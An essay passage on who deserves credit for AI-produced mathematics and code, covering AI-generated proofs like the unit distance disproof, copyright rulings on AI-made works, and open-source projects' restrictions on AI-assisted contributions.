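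OpenAI drew a similar distinction in August 2026, when it announced ten results in mathematics and computer science. It took responsibility for their correctness but said that its system had generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they were produced. One of the Leiden Declaration's authors called this position "extremely political" because the company took all the responsibility and none of the credit. But a company that has formalized the proofs and employs people who can correct them is probably better able to answer for them than an amateur who submits a chatbot's proof alone.

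The main objection to the proposal is that separating credit from blame weakens the reason to be careful. The reader who called it nonsensical to hold software accountable thinks that whoever gets credit for the good parts of a publication should also take the blame for the bad ones. A company that wants credit for its system's successes should therefore accept liability for the system's failures. In *Scholarship in the Age of AI*, Bastian Rieck sets a stronger condition for AI co-authorship, which is that people have begun to treat the system as a person. Until then, Rieck writes, researchers can't pass their responsibility to a tool.

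A more modest alternative is to keep machines off the byline and describe their part elsewhere. Robert Braun's CRediT-AI framework, summarised in IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, would specify where AI shaped each human contribution and leave responsibility with people. That would give readers more detail than a machine's name on the byline, which wouldn't show whether the machine proved the theorem or drew the diagrams.

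The co-author proposal answers COPE's objection, provided at least one human author can explain and correct the paper. ACM could require that and still list the machine as a co-author. The rules on accountability can't settle whether the machine deserves to be listed, because that is a question about credit.

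## The view that credit should follow the contribution, including the AI's

OpenAI's paper disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture, published in May 2026, lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Anthropic goes further and lists its model, Claude, as an author. Both companies depart from the custom of listing people as authors, and some mathematicians think the custom should change. They think credit should go to whoever or whatever did the work, so if a machine found a proof, no person should be named as its discoverer.

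### Who found the unit distance proof

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives many more than that. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had found arrangements that exceed the conjectured limit, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

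Many people had some part in this. Gasarch (2026), in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, named one OpenAI researcher who had used the model and two who had checked the proof, and told a reader that perhaps these three should have been the authors. After Bubeck objected that the whole company had earned the result, Gasarch deferred to him. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, most of the nine at universities, say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The nine simplified the proof, and they trace crucial ideas in it to earlier number theorists, who had used them for other purposes. One of the nine, Will Sawin, realised after reading the proof that a step in which the model used several prime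 numbers needs only one, and in a paper of his own he showed that δ can be 0.014.

AI also wrote the prompt, so tracing the work back to it doesn't lead to a human author either. A reader of Lance Fortnow's *Authorship in the AI Age* supposed that the author should then be the person who wrote the prompt used to generate that prompt.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, thinks the proof was AI-assisted, and some of Gasarch's readers suspect that engineers spent a long time tuning the system. OpenAI says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's questions and hadn't aimed it at this one. If the companion paper is right that the model produced the proof in a single attempt, people did little beyond choosing the collection before the proof existed, and the mathematics is AI-generated.

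Fortnow, a computer scientist, agrees with Bubeck about this paper. He compares it to a famous physics paper on the Higgs boson, which is signed "ATLAS Collaboration" at the top and names its nearly three thousand authors only on the last pages. He thinks that if OpenAI publishes the result, it should list its people the same way, and at least one of them should handle the legal questions.

He would treat a released model differently. If someone outside OpenAI used one to settle another open problem, even with a single prompt, he thinks they should disclose what the model did but needn't add OpenAI as an author, because the model would by then be a tool. The rule is workable but hard to reconcile with crediting contributions, since the model does the same work before and after its release.

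### Naming Claude

Another of Fortnow's readers noted that Anthropic had announced its own disproof of the conjecture, "so now we have 'Claude' as an author". In August Anthropic published what it called "Claude's paper" on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2% by combining methods from several earlier papers.

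Jarred Sumner, the employee who prompted Claude, isn't a mathematician. He asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself, and it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. He asked again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, further runs of the model working on parts of the job. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Two Anthropic mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts, and another employee worked with Claude on a formal proof. It would be odd to credit Sumner with discovering a theorem in number theory, and not much better to credit the people who checked it afterwards.

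Practice isn't settled, even inside the AI companies. Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who checked that paper, presented his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as work he had done with Claude, according to Pagel. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that in February four theoretical physicists shared a byline with Kevin Weil of OpenAI, whom they included "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Other researchers simply acknowledge the help. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share doing so rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

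### Why OpenAI left people off

OpenAI objected to putting human names on its ten August results mainly because they would mislead readers about who found the arguments. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that a human byline would also misrepresent "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". It doesn't elaborate on this second point, but one reason may be how little the results cost. By its figures, none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, and finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. If people could sign results they had obtained that cheaply, readers would learn less from a signature on five years of somebody's work.

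This is a good argument for leaving off people who didn't find the proof, but a weaker one for listing the company. OpenAI says the system generated the arguments, so an honest byline would seem to name either the system, as Anthropic's does, or nobody. Both companies' bylines also advertise a product. Guo would rather have authors say what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and name the product only in a separate technical record where someone needs it.

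Honest attribution also means crediting the people whose ideas the AI used. Within days of the announcement, Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported complaints that two of the ten results drew on recent human ideas without citing them properly. In September, another dispute over credit followed OpenAI's announcement that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. The company denied any ties to other research, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. A human author can at least try to remember which papers they consulted, but the makers of a model trained on most of the literature may not know what it drew on, and then they can't say how much of the result was new.

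Michael Harris points out in *Quick clarification on authorship* that ACM requires human authors, so OpenAI would have to find some before it could publish any of the ten papers in an ACM journal. OpenAI would then be naming as authors people who, by its own account, didn't produce the arguments.

### Gowers's autonomous mathematician

Timothy Gowers, who wrote the companion paper with eight others, attended the workshop that led to the Leiden Declaration but hasn't signed it. The declaration reserves credit for humans. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers explains his doubts with a thought experiment.

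Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature by itself, picks out open problems and solves many of them. It also turns its solutions into formal proofs, so nobody seriously doubts that they are correct. There would then be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for", and Gowers asks whether mathematicians should call such results undesirable for that reason. To answer the objection that the proofs would be unreadable, he adds a language model that explains each one in as much detail as anyone wants.

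He admits that this world would take much of the fun out of mathematics, and that he would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years. But he distrusts this as a reason to resist, because it would mean doing mathematics the slow way just because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys it. Perhaps people would mind theorems without owners no more than they mind stars that aren't named after astronomers.

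Gowers was already thinking along these lines in 2000. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes an essay from that year in which he imagined a mathematician talking to a helpful computer "in two or three decades' time".

Thomas Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, has declined to endorse the declaration partly on the same grounds. Harris reports this in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, having run into Hales at a congress in Philadelphia. According to Harris, Hales and Gowers both regard an AI as the legitimate author of the unit distance disproof. Gowers is more cautious in his own post, where he writes that nobody has credited the solution to a human and that nobody should. That leaves open whether the machine deserves the credit or the theorem has no author.

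Geordie Williamson, of the University of Sydney, signed the Leiden Declaration. In a comment on its *Signatories* page, he supports several of its points without reservation but calls it "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors. This is a judgement about what people will accept, and he could hold it while still wishing the restriction were realistic.

### Harris's reply

Harris supports the declaration's position on authorship as a political choice, because he regards authorship as a social convention that communities settle according to their values. His best evidence comes from the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics. In 1988 the collaboration running a new detector at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on every physics paper, and its engineers as well on the first. In 1994 another group, at Fermilab near Chicago, required authors to work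 twelve hours a week on the experiment, a threshold that doesn't follow from the idea of an author.

Harris is surely right about that, but people can still ask whether a convention serves its purpose. If readers use a byline to learn who found something, a rule that puts people's names on a machine's proof misinforms them, even if the profession adopted it democratically. The rule might still be worth having for another purpose, such as making sure that someone is accountable for the paper.

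His own test is that an author must intend to be one. He says that if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the pile wouldn't be the proof's author. He wonders whether Gowers's machine would have intentions, and if so, why it would want to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer.

The example of the blocks is a good reason to require more than output. A system that tries hundreds of approaches, tests them and drops the bad ones is much less like a falling pile, though this doesn't prove that it wants anything. Harris's test also gives an awkward result for Claude's paper on the zeros. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic calls the resulting theorem an unintended byproduct. If Claude had no intentions, nobody set out to prove that theorem. The test would then keep Claude off the byline without giving a reason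 to put Sumner on it, and the theorem would go uncredited, like Gowers's unnamed stars.

Harris also appeals to the law. After a Union Carbide tank leaked poisonous gas at Bhopal, courts spent decades considering who was responsible, and nobody suggested that the tank was. This supports holding companies liable for what their machines do. But it has little bearing on credit. OpenAI has accepted responsibility for its ten proofs, and it can do that while denying that any of its staff thought of them.

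### Subtracting what a machine could do

People still need credit to get jobs and grants, whether or not AI receives credit too. Guo's scheme is a way to measure the human contribution. It subtracts everything that standard tools could reproduce, regardless of who used AI.

Suppose a paper contains a new question, a survey of earlier work, a lemma, a computer search for counterexamples and a new definition that makes the main proof short. Standard tools can now do the survey, the search and probably the lemma. Guo would credit the author for the question, the definition and taking responsibility for the mathematics, which he counts as a human contribution. He would give a little extra credit for a clear account of failed attempts. Nobody would get credit for the parts that standard tools can do, because he regards AI as a tool, like a high-speed train that carries passengers a long way but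 doesn't choose where they should go.

It is hard to know what a tool could have done. Gasarch would like to see whether OpenAI's models could have proved a celebrated 2011 theorem on a related problem, about how many different distances there must be between the points in a set. No one can run that test now, because the models have access to the published proof. The same goes for any published theorem, since a model may reproduce the proof easily because the theorem's author did the hard part. To judge fairly, a committee would have to use tools from before the paper appeared, if they were still available.

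### Rewarding whoever explains the proof

In Gowers's example, Person A gets a language model to solve an important problem with one prompt, and a formal proof removes any doubt about the answer. Person B works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks Person B should get "the lion's share of the credit". This credit would be less like admiration for talent and speed, and more like the gratitude people feel towards someone who has written a beautiful textbook.

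He worries about losing the community that understands mathematics. He imagines a pandemic that kills all the mathematicians and nobody else. The literature would survive, but reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer saw any point in spending years becoming experts. Rewarding explanation would give them a reason to do it.

So his scheme partly rewards what mathematics will need, and credit may not strictly follow contribution. In the unit distance case, it would favour the nine who digested the proof, including Gowers, over the employee who ran the model. Guo's scheme would credit Sawin's improvement if standard tools couldn't have matched it. There is slight evidence that they couldn't, since Fortnow's reader says Claude's version had a weaker bound than Sawin's.

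The two schemes conflict over routine exposition. Guo lists filling in omitted steps, tidying notation and producing alternative presentations among the things AI already does well, so he would give Person B no credit for much of the work Gowers wants to thank them for, though he would still credit a new way of organising the theory. Gowers anticipates this problem, asking why "ChatGPT 8.2" shouldn't have a short chat with a reader about their background and taste, and then write the ideal textbook for that reader.

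Giovanni Mongardi raises a different objection, in a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. Everyone condemns a mathematician who buys a finished paper, rewrites it and learns what is in it, but some people accept one who prompts a language model with a known question, understands the answer and writes it up. Mongardi thinks nobody could tell the two apart, and concludes that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. This argument counts against claiming to have discovered the theorem. But someone who says that the proof came from elsewhere can still claim credit for explaining it, which is all Gowers's scheme needs.

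In many cases, the division between A and B will also be unclear. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a theorem that emerges after hundreds or perhaps thousands of prompts from a person who chose the problem, guided the search and selected the final argument. He proposes a website where mathematicians can openly examine, correct and attribute such proofs. An open record would at least show who found each mistake.

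### Hiring by conversation

Etingof and Gerovitch would make the division of credit matter less. They expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication lists, and they want departments to consider talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work when hiring, rather than rely on papers alone. *The Dialectical Theorem* similarly expects mathematicians to show that they have added to human understanding, which can include translating AI's mathematics for others.

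An oral examination tests what *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) calls "live mathematical ownership". Students may prepare with AI, but during the exam they have to explain their reasoning, respond to questions and repair mistakes. The paper suggests asking what fails when a condition is removed. For the lemma about loops in networks, an examiner could ask why the network has to be finite. A student who understands the proof might draw an endless chain of points, each linked to the next, which has a link for every point but no loop.

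Assessing candidates through conversation would partly answer the early-career mathematician who asked how committees could recognise ability once AI can replicate papers. It might not reassure another respondent in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, who worries about "how maths will remain meritocratic", because conversation favours people who think quickly and speak the examiner's language well. Gowers would like mathematicians to admire speed less. Conversation also takes far more time than reading a publication list, so a department with 400 applicants would probably still use papers to choose whom to invite.

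### The student who forwarded the emails

These proposals lead to different results in a case Fortnow describes. A professor and a student write a paper together by email with equal effort, so both expect to be authors. The professor then discovers that the student was mostly feeding the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow thinks the student should be removed as an author, but that it would feel strange for the professor to publish the paper as sole author.

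| Proposal | Professor | Student | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans can be authors | Sole author | Off the paper | Disclosed as a tool |
| Credit follows contribution | Credit for half | None | Credit for half |
| Guo | Credit for whatever standard tools couldn't do | None | None |
| Gowers | Most of the credit, if the professor explains the result | None | Little |
| Etingof and Gerovitch | Discussion shows what the professor understands | Discussion shows that the student understands little | Not a candidate |

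All of them deny the student credit, but they differ widely in how much they give the professor. A rule that only humans can be authors gives the professor the whole byline for half the work. Guo's scheme may give the professor less than half the credit, because a chatbot that worked as an equal partner for months could perhaps have done some of the professor's share too. That seems harsh on someone who did the work honestly and thought a student was doing the rest.

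Suppose the student studied every reply before forwarding it, then gives the clearest seminar yet on the result. Under Guo's subtraction, the student still gets no credit unless the seminar contains an idea that standard tools couldn't supply. Gowers's scheme could give the student more credit than the professor. Etingof and Gerovitch's hiring committee would also be impressed if it didn't know about the emails. None of this excuses the deception, which a department would have to deal with separately.

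### Less credit, the same blame

If the forwarded lemmas are right, the student deserves no credit for finding them, but if one is wrong, the professor can fairly blame the student for sending it unchecked. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues made the general argument in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023). People usually earn credit through skill or effort, and an AI system may have supplied both, but they can deserve blame just for being careless.

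*Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful with an ordinary language model, with a model trained further on that person's own earlier writing, or with no AI. They generally gave more credit for beneficial results to users of the personalised model than to users of the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to the blame for harmful results, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed users of either model more than people who had used no AI.

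Credit therefore rose when more of the user's own work had gone into the machine, while blame mostly stayed the same. The result fits the asymmetry, though comparing two kinds of AI user is only an indirect test of whether AI users get less credit than people who work alone. It also suggests that the public doesn't follow the principle, defended by one of Harris's readers, that credit and blame should go to the same party. The participants weren't mathematicians, and they judged imaginary people. But if hiring committees judge in the same way, a young mathematician who admits to using AI will get less credit for a correct theorem and no leniency for a wrong one. Mathematicians in that position would have a strong reason to check their proofs, but they would also be tempted not to mention the AI.

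## What copyright law protects in a mixed work

Copyright determines who can stop other people from copying a work, however credit is shared under these schemes. It arises as soon as somebody writes the work down or otherwise records it. In the United States it protects only what a human authored, so officials consider who made each part of a mixed work.

Copyright covers only the expression in a work, meaning its particular words, shapes or lines of code, and not the ideas behind it. A mathematician who writes up an AI proof in her own words owns the copyright in her wording, but nobody owns the theorem, whether a person or an AI found it.

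### A picture with no human author

In *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, Bomboy (2026) recounts how the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing as its author the Creativity Machine, a system he had built that produced it. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in Thaler v. Perlmutter. Under the Copyright Act, protection generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or widower. The judges concluded that such provisions make sense only if authors are human. Courts had already rejected copyright claims on behalf of a monkey that took photographs and over a garden of wildflowers.

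The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 but could still take up the question in another case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out. Because Thaler had claimed no creative part in the picture himself, the appeals court didn't decide how much a person who uses AI has to contribute, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026).

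### What the human keeps

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that using AI to assist human creativity doesn't affect copyright protection. Purely AI-generated material gets no protection, but people keep copyright in their own expression when a work also contains such material. They can also hold copyright in their creative selection or arrangement of AI output, and in their creative changes to it.

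The Office had already divided a work in this way. Kristina Kashtanova registered a comic book, "Zarya of the Dawn", without mentioning that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. When the Office found out, it replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covered the text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and text on each page, but not the pictures themselves. On this view, anyone may copy a single picture from the book, but not its pages.

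Applicants for copyright registration must briefly disclaim any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. This doesn't seem to deter many people, since the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports thousands of registrations for works created using AI. The novelist who rewrote every line of an AI draft could register her sentences, but she probably couldn't stop another writer from borrowing the plot, because the AI system invented it.

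### Why the Office thinks prompts aren't enough

According to the Office, an author is the person who turns an idea into fixed expression. A prompt conveys an idea, and the AI system determines how it is expressed. The Office gives the example of a Midjourney prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears and a rainbow background. The four resulting pictures showed different rabbits in different poses. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. The Office argues that if one prompt can produce such different pictures, the person who wrote it didn't determine what any of them looks like.

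In the Copyright Office's view, revising and resubmitting a prompt doesn't make the user the author of the resulting picture. The Office calls this "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The user is in the same position as an art collector who rejects several paintings before accepting one.

Jason Allen is testing this reasoning in court. He entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, chose an image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The result, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, but he wanted to register the whole picture and sued in September 2024.

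### The comparison with photography

Allen's best argument is that photographers also rely on a machine. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde, although the company that copied it argued that a photograph is a mechanical record with no author. Photographers can hold copyright in pictures even when chance played a part in them. Allen says the Copyright Office demands that AI users control the result with a precision it has never demanded from anyone else.

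The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the Court relied on Sarony's choices in posing Wilde, arranging the costume and draperies, and setting the light and shade. It adds that photographers don't own everything in their pictures. In a later case about a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback, the court held that the copyright didn't cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

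This reply helps the objection. If a photographer can own some elements of a picture without owning the church, someone who writes a prompt could own the elements that the prompt determined and nothing else. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) makes roughly this argument. Sookman notes that American courts can protect a story's plot, setting and sequence of events even when nobody has copied its words. Someone who gives an AI system a detailed outline has therefore supplied material that copyright would protect in a novel, and Sookman thinks it could stay protected when the system writes the sentences. The protection would be "thin", covering only what came from the prompt.

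The Office accepts a similar principle. If a user uploads her own drawing, she keeps the copyright in whatever remains visible in the output. It is hard to see why a ten-page outline should be treated differently. The Office seems right about the rabbits, but its conclusion is too broad because it also covers long prompts that themselves contain a good deal of expression.

The Office and its critics also disagree about chance. The Office contrasts prompting with the work of Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land but applied it himself. The National Law Review objects that many artists work much as prompt writers do, turning small random acts into integral parts of a picture. Allen cites a 1951 court opinion suggesting that an engraver who slipped when startled by thunder could adopt the result as his own. The Office answers that the engraver's hand made the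 slip, whereas Midjourney made Allen's picture. Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make anyone its owner.

His case may not settle much about longer prompts, because he refused to disclose his. He said disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick. He gave the Office only a general description, covering things like genre, tone, colour and composition.

The technology has also changed since 2022. Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole. The Office says his case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025, which let people edit an image by asking in plain English. Someone who tells a model to keep the figure, lower the lamp and turn the dress green has much more control than Allen had. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* quotes the Office as saying that "a different conclusion may be called for"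 if prompts came to control the output closely.

Allen's case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The ruling will probably be the first by an American court on how much human direction is enough for copyright. In May Ankit Sahni brought a second case, which may be harder for the Office to win. He took a photograph of a sunset and had AI software redo it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. His photograph is still recognisable in the result, so it isn't obvious what he should disclaim. Even if Allen or Sahni wins, the court might only tell the Office to look at the facts again.

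### Beijing and London

The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in November 2023. A man named Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a blogger used the picture without his permission to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author because he had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them until he got the picture he wanted. It regarded the AI system as his tool and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. Li's method was much like Allen's, so the two authorities differ mainly over whether such choices amount to authorship. The ruling doesn't protect every AI image in China, because courts there still look at what the person contributed.

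British law can protect a work that has no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. For a chatbot's essay, that person could be the user or perhaps the company that runs the chatbot. Courts have rarely interpreted the rule, and it is unclear how a work without a human author can meet the usual test of originality, which requires an author's own intellectual creation. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether to keep, clarify or abolish the rule, which remains in force until Parliament changes it.

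Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's Copyright Office accepted that AI-generated work can have copyright. But the office refused an application that named an AI system, DABUS, as author, after the system's American creator wouldn't amend the application.

### Code and the Developer Certificate of Origin

Programmers who rely on prompts have a weak claim to authorship under American law. In S.O.S. v. Payday (1989), a woman had told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. An appeals court held that she wasn't an author because she had written none of the code. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, someone who gives the same instructions to a coding agent isn't an author either.

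This matters to open-source projects because their licences depend on copyright. Some licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code. The owner of a program can enforce that condition, but nobody can enforce it for the AI-generated parts alone if nobody owns them. The AI system may also have reproduced code that belongs to somebody else.

The Developer Certificate of Origin deals with this second problem. Linux developers introduced it in 2004, and many other projects have adopted it. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line to their code, contributors certify one of three things: that they created at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it; that, to the best of their knowledge, it builds on work with a suitable licence; or that they are passing on unchanged code that somebody else has certified.

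The QEMU project, which makes a program that lets one computer imitate another, cited this certificate when it refused AI-generated code in 2025. Its developers argued that contributors can't know enough about a model's output to certify it, because models learn from code under many licences and the law on their output is unsettled. Gentoo, a version of Linux with a similar certificate, banned AI contributions in 2024, partly over copyright. The operating system NetBSD has its own rules instead of the certificate, but its developers had the same worry. They presume that AI-generated code is "tainted" and require written approval before anyone adds it.

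The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for running data centres, takes the opposite view in a policy it revised in September 2026. Contributors may sign for AI-generated code as long as they take responsibility for all of it and check their right to submit it. The foundation notes that public-domain code, which nobody owns, is compatible with every open-source licence. If nobody owns AI output, contributors don't need anyone's permission to use it.

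That answers only part of QEMU's argument, because someone else may own the copyright in a passage that the user doesn't own. The Linux Foundation mentions tools that flag output resembling existing code and identify that code's licence. These tools reduce the risk but may miss a copy with small changes. Someone who pastes code from a website without permission usually knows they have copied it, whereas someone using a model may not know that its output repeats an existing program. QEMU's argument is therefore strong for long, distinctive passages but weak for the one-line calendar fix, because there are only a few sensible ways to write it.

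### A program that is half AI-generated

Suppose a programmer builds a calendar program of 2,000 lines. She writes the 1,000 lines that handle repeating events herself. A coding agent writes the other 1,000 from short requests. She keeps its 600 lines for the display unchanged and substantially reworks its 400 lines for importing files. The table shows what she would probably own in the United States.

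| Part | What she owns | What a rival may do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating events | Her code, but not the method it uses | Write different code that does the same job |
| Display | Nothing | Copy it, even into a product whose code is secret |
| File import | Her changes, if they are creative enough | Copy whatever remains of the agent's version |
| Organisation of the whole | Her creative choices, if function didn't dictate them | Use the same parts in a different arrangement |

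If she registers the program, she has to disclaim the AI-generated code. If she publishes it under a licence that requires others to share their changes, a rival who copies the whole program must comply, but one who takes only the display need not. The rival may not know which lines the agent wrote, but a label such as "Assisted-by" would give them a clue. Disclosing the use of AI can therefore make part of a program easier to take.

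Suppose that 40 lines of the display match a program whose owner never allowed anyone to reuse it. The owner can object even though the programmer had never seen that code. The programmer would have to remove the lines or get permission. If she had signed the certificate, her statement that she had the right to submit them would have been wrong.

### Legal authors and deserved credit

The law often assigns copyright differently from how people would assign credit. If the programmer had written her half as part of her job, American law would normally treat her employer as its author. The law also ignores effort, so the hours Allen spent on 624 prompts don't count in his favour, while a tourist can own the copyright in a photograph that took a second. In mathematics, discovering a theorem earns credit but no copyright.

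Leaving out a person's name can wrong them even when they lose no money. So Yeon Kim, of the University of California, Berkeley, makes this point in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026). Kim thinks a theory based on John Locke's ideas about labour explains why creative work deserves protection but can't fully explain why misattribution is wrong, so Kim also draws on Confucian ideas about an author's dignity. For example, a film studio that owns a script outright can still treat its writer badly by leaving her name off.

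## The view that reviewers may refuse or limit AI-made submissions

QEMU's developers refused AI-generated code because of copyright. In May 2026, in *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, QEMU developer Paolo Bonzini (2026) proposed relaxing the ban but gave a second reason for keeping some limits. He wrote that AI makes a patch (a proposed change) easier to produce but no easier to understand, and that it may even make reviewing harder, because a reviewer can no longer assume that the sender has thought about every line.

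Writing a patch by hand used to take hours, which deterred most careless contributors. AI tools have largely removed that obstacle, but volunteers still have to read the submissions. On this view, volunteers don't owe strangers any particular amount of time, so they may decide which submissions to read, even if they turn away some good ones.

Appearance no longer helps reviewers choose among submissions. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Jynn Nelson (2026) writes that polished work no longer shows effort or understanding, and lists this first among the problems that led five teams working on the Rust programming language to adopt rules in August. Developers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, described some AI-assisted submissions as work that looked very neat but "did nothing it said it did".

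Bug reports have the same problem. Alex Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, recounts that one person sent QEMU 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. Another report was nearly 4,000 words long and included its own testing program. A developer who read it for a while could work out that QEMU may shut down if someone feeds it corrupted data while moving a running virtual machine to another computer. Bennée still couldn't tell whether the bug was serious, and thought an expert would have to look at it.

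### Twenty hours of review

Suppose a project's volunteers have 20 hours a week for reviewing. Each week they receive ten good submissions, which take an hour and a half each to review, and ten poor ones, which take half an hour each to read and reject. The volunteers have just enough time to review them all.

Now suppose the number of poor submissions rises tenfold. *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, by codenote, reports an increase of about that size in bad pull requests to Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer. The volunteers would need 65 hours to review everything. If they review submissions in the order they arrive, they will get to about three of the ten good ones and spend more than three-quarters of their time on poor ones. If the poor ones are polished enough to take as long to review as the good ones, the volunteers will get to only about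 one good submission a week.

Other contributors suffer as well as the reviewers. Seven people did good work that nobody read, and some of them won't contribute again.

### Four bans

Gentoo's council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid contributions made with the help of AI language tools, as Michał Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved*. Górny had given three reasons for a ban, according to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. He thought AI companies ignored copyright, he didn't trust every contributor to spot plausible nonsense, and he objected to the industry's waste of energy and treatment of workers. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

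NetBSD followed in May 2024 for licensing reasons, which Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) describes. NetBSD's developers put AI output under an existing rule about code that the person committing it didn't write. NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) shows that under this rule, developers already had to check where other people's code came from.

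QEMU banned AI-generated code in June 2025, basing the ban on the certificate that contributors sign. The ban also covered code that reviewers only suspected came from AI. QEMU's *Code provenance* still let people use AI for research and debugging if none of its output went into the patch. Daniel Berrangé, who proposed the ban, thought it best to "start strict and safe, then relax", and expected the policy to change as the tools matured and the law became clearer.

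The Zig programming language's ban on AI-made contributions is based much more on reviewers' time. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Loris Cro (2026) explains that a maintainer could often make a change faster than they could help a newcomer finish it. Zig's developers help anyway, betting that the newcomer will learn the code and become someone the team can trust, which is worth more than the first pull request.

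AI has made it riskier for Zig to spend time on new contributors. Zig received pull requests that didn't compile, and some first contributions were 10,000 lines long. Some contributors denied using a language model, but they were obviously passing on a chatbot's mistakes in their replies to reviewers. Cro accepts that someone who uses a language model could still be a good contributor. But Zig already has more newcomers than it can help, so he thinks it would be irrational to take the extra risk of choosing those who use one.

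The developers of Godot, software for making video games, also count on training newcomers. The Godot Foundation says in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) that reviewing is tedious but rewarding when it helps educate a future maintainer. Reviewers find it much harder to justify giving up their free time when their advice goes to a machine.

This also explains why LLVM reserves some easy problems for people working without AI. A maintainer or a coding agent could fix the calendar program's missing last day in a few minutes. If the project leaves the bug for a beginner, it gets the fix later but may gain a programmer who knows how the calendar works.

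### Limits short of a ban

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, uses AI heavily himself, but in August 2025 he began asking contributors to disclose their use of it. In January 2026 he restricted AI-assisted pull requests to problems that the project had already accepted as worth fixing. In February he began requiring all newcomers to write a request without AI and have someone vouch for them before sending any code. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people nobody has vouched for, and repeat offenders go on a public list that other projects can consult.

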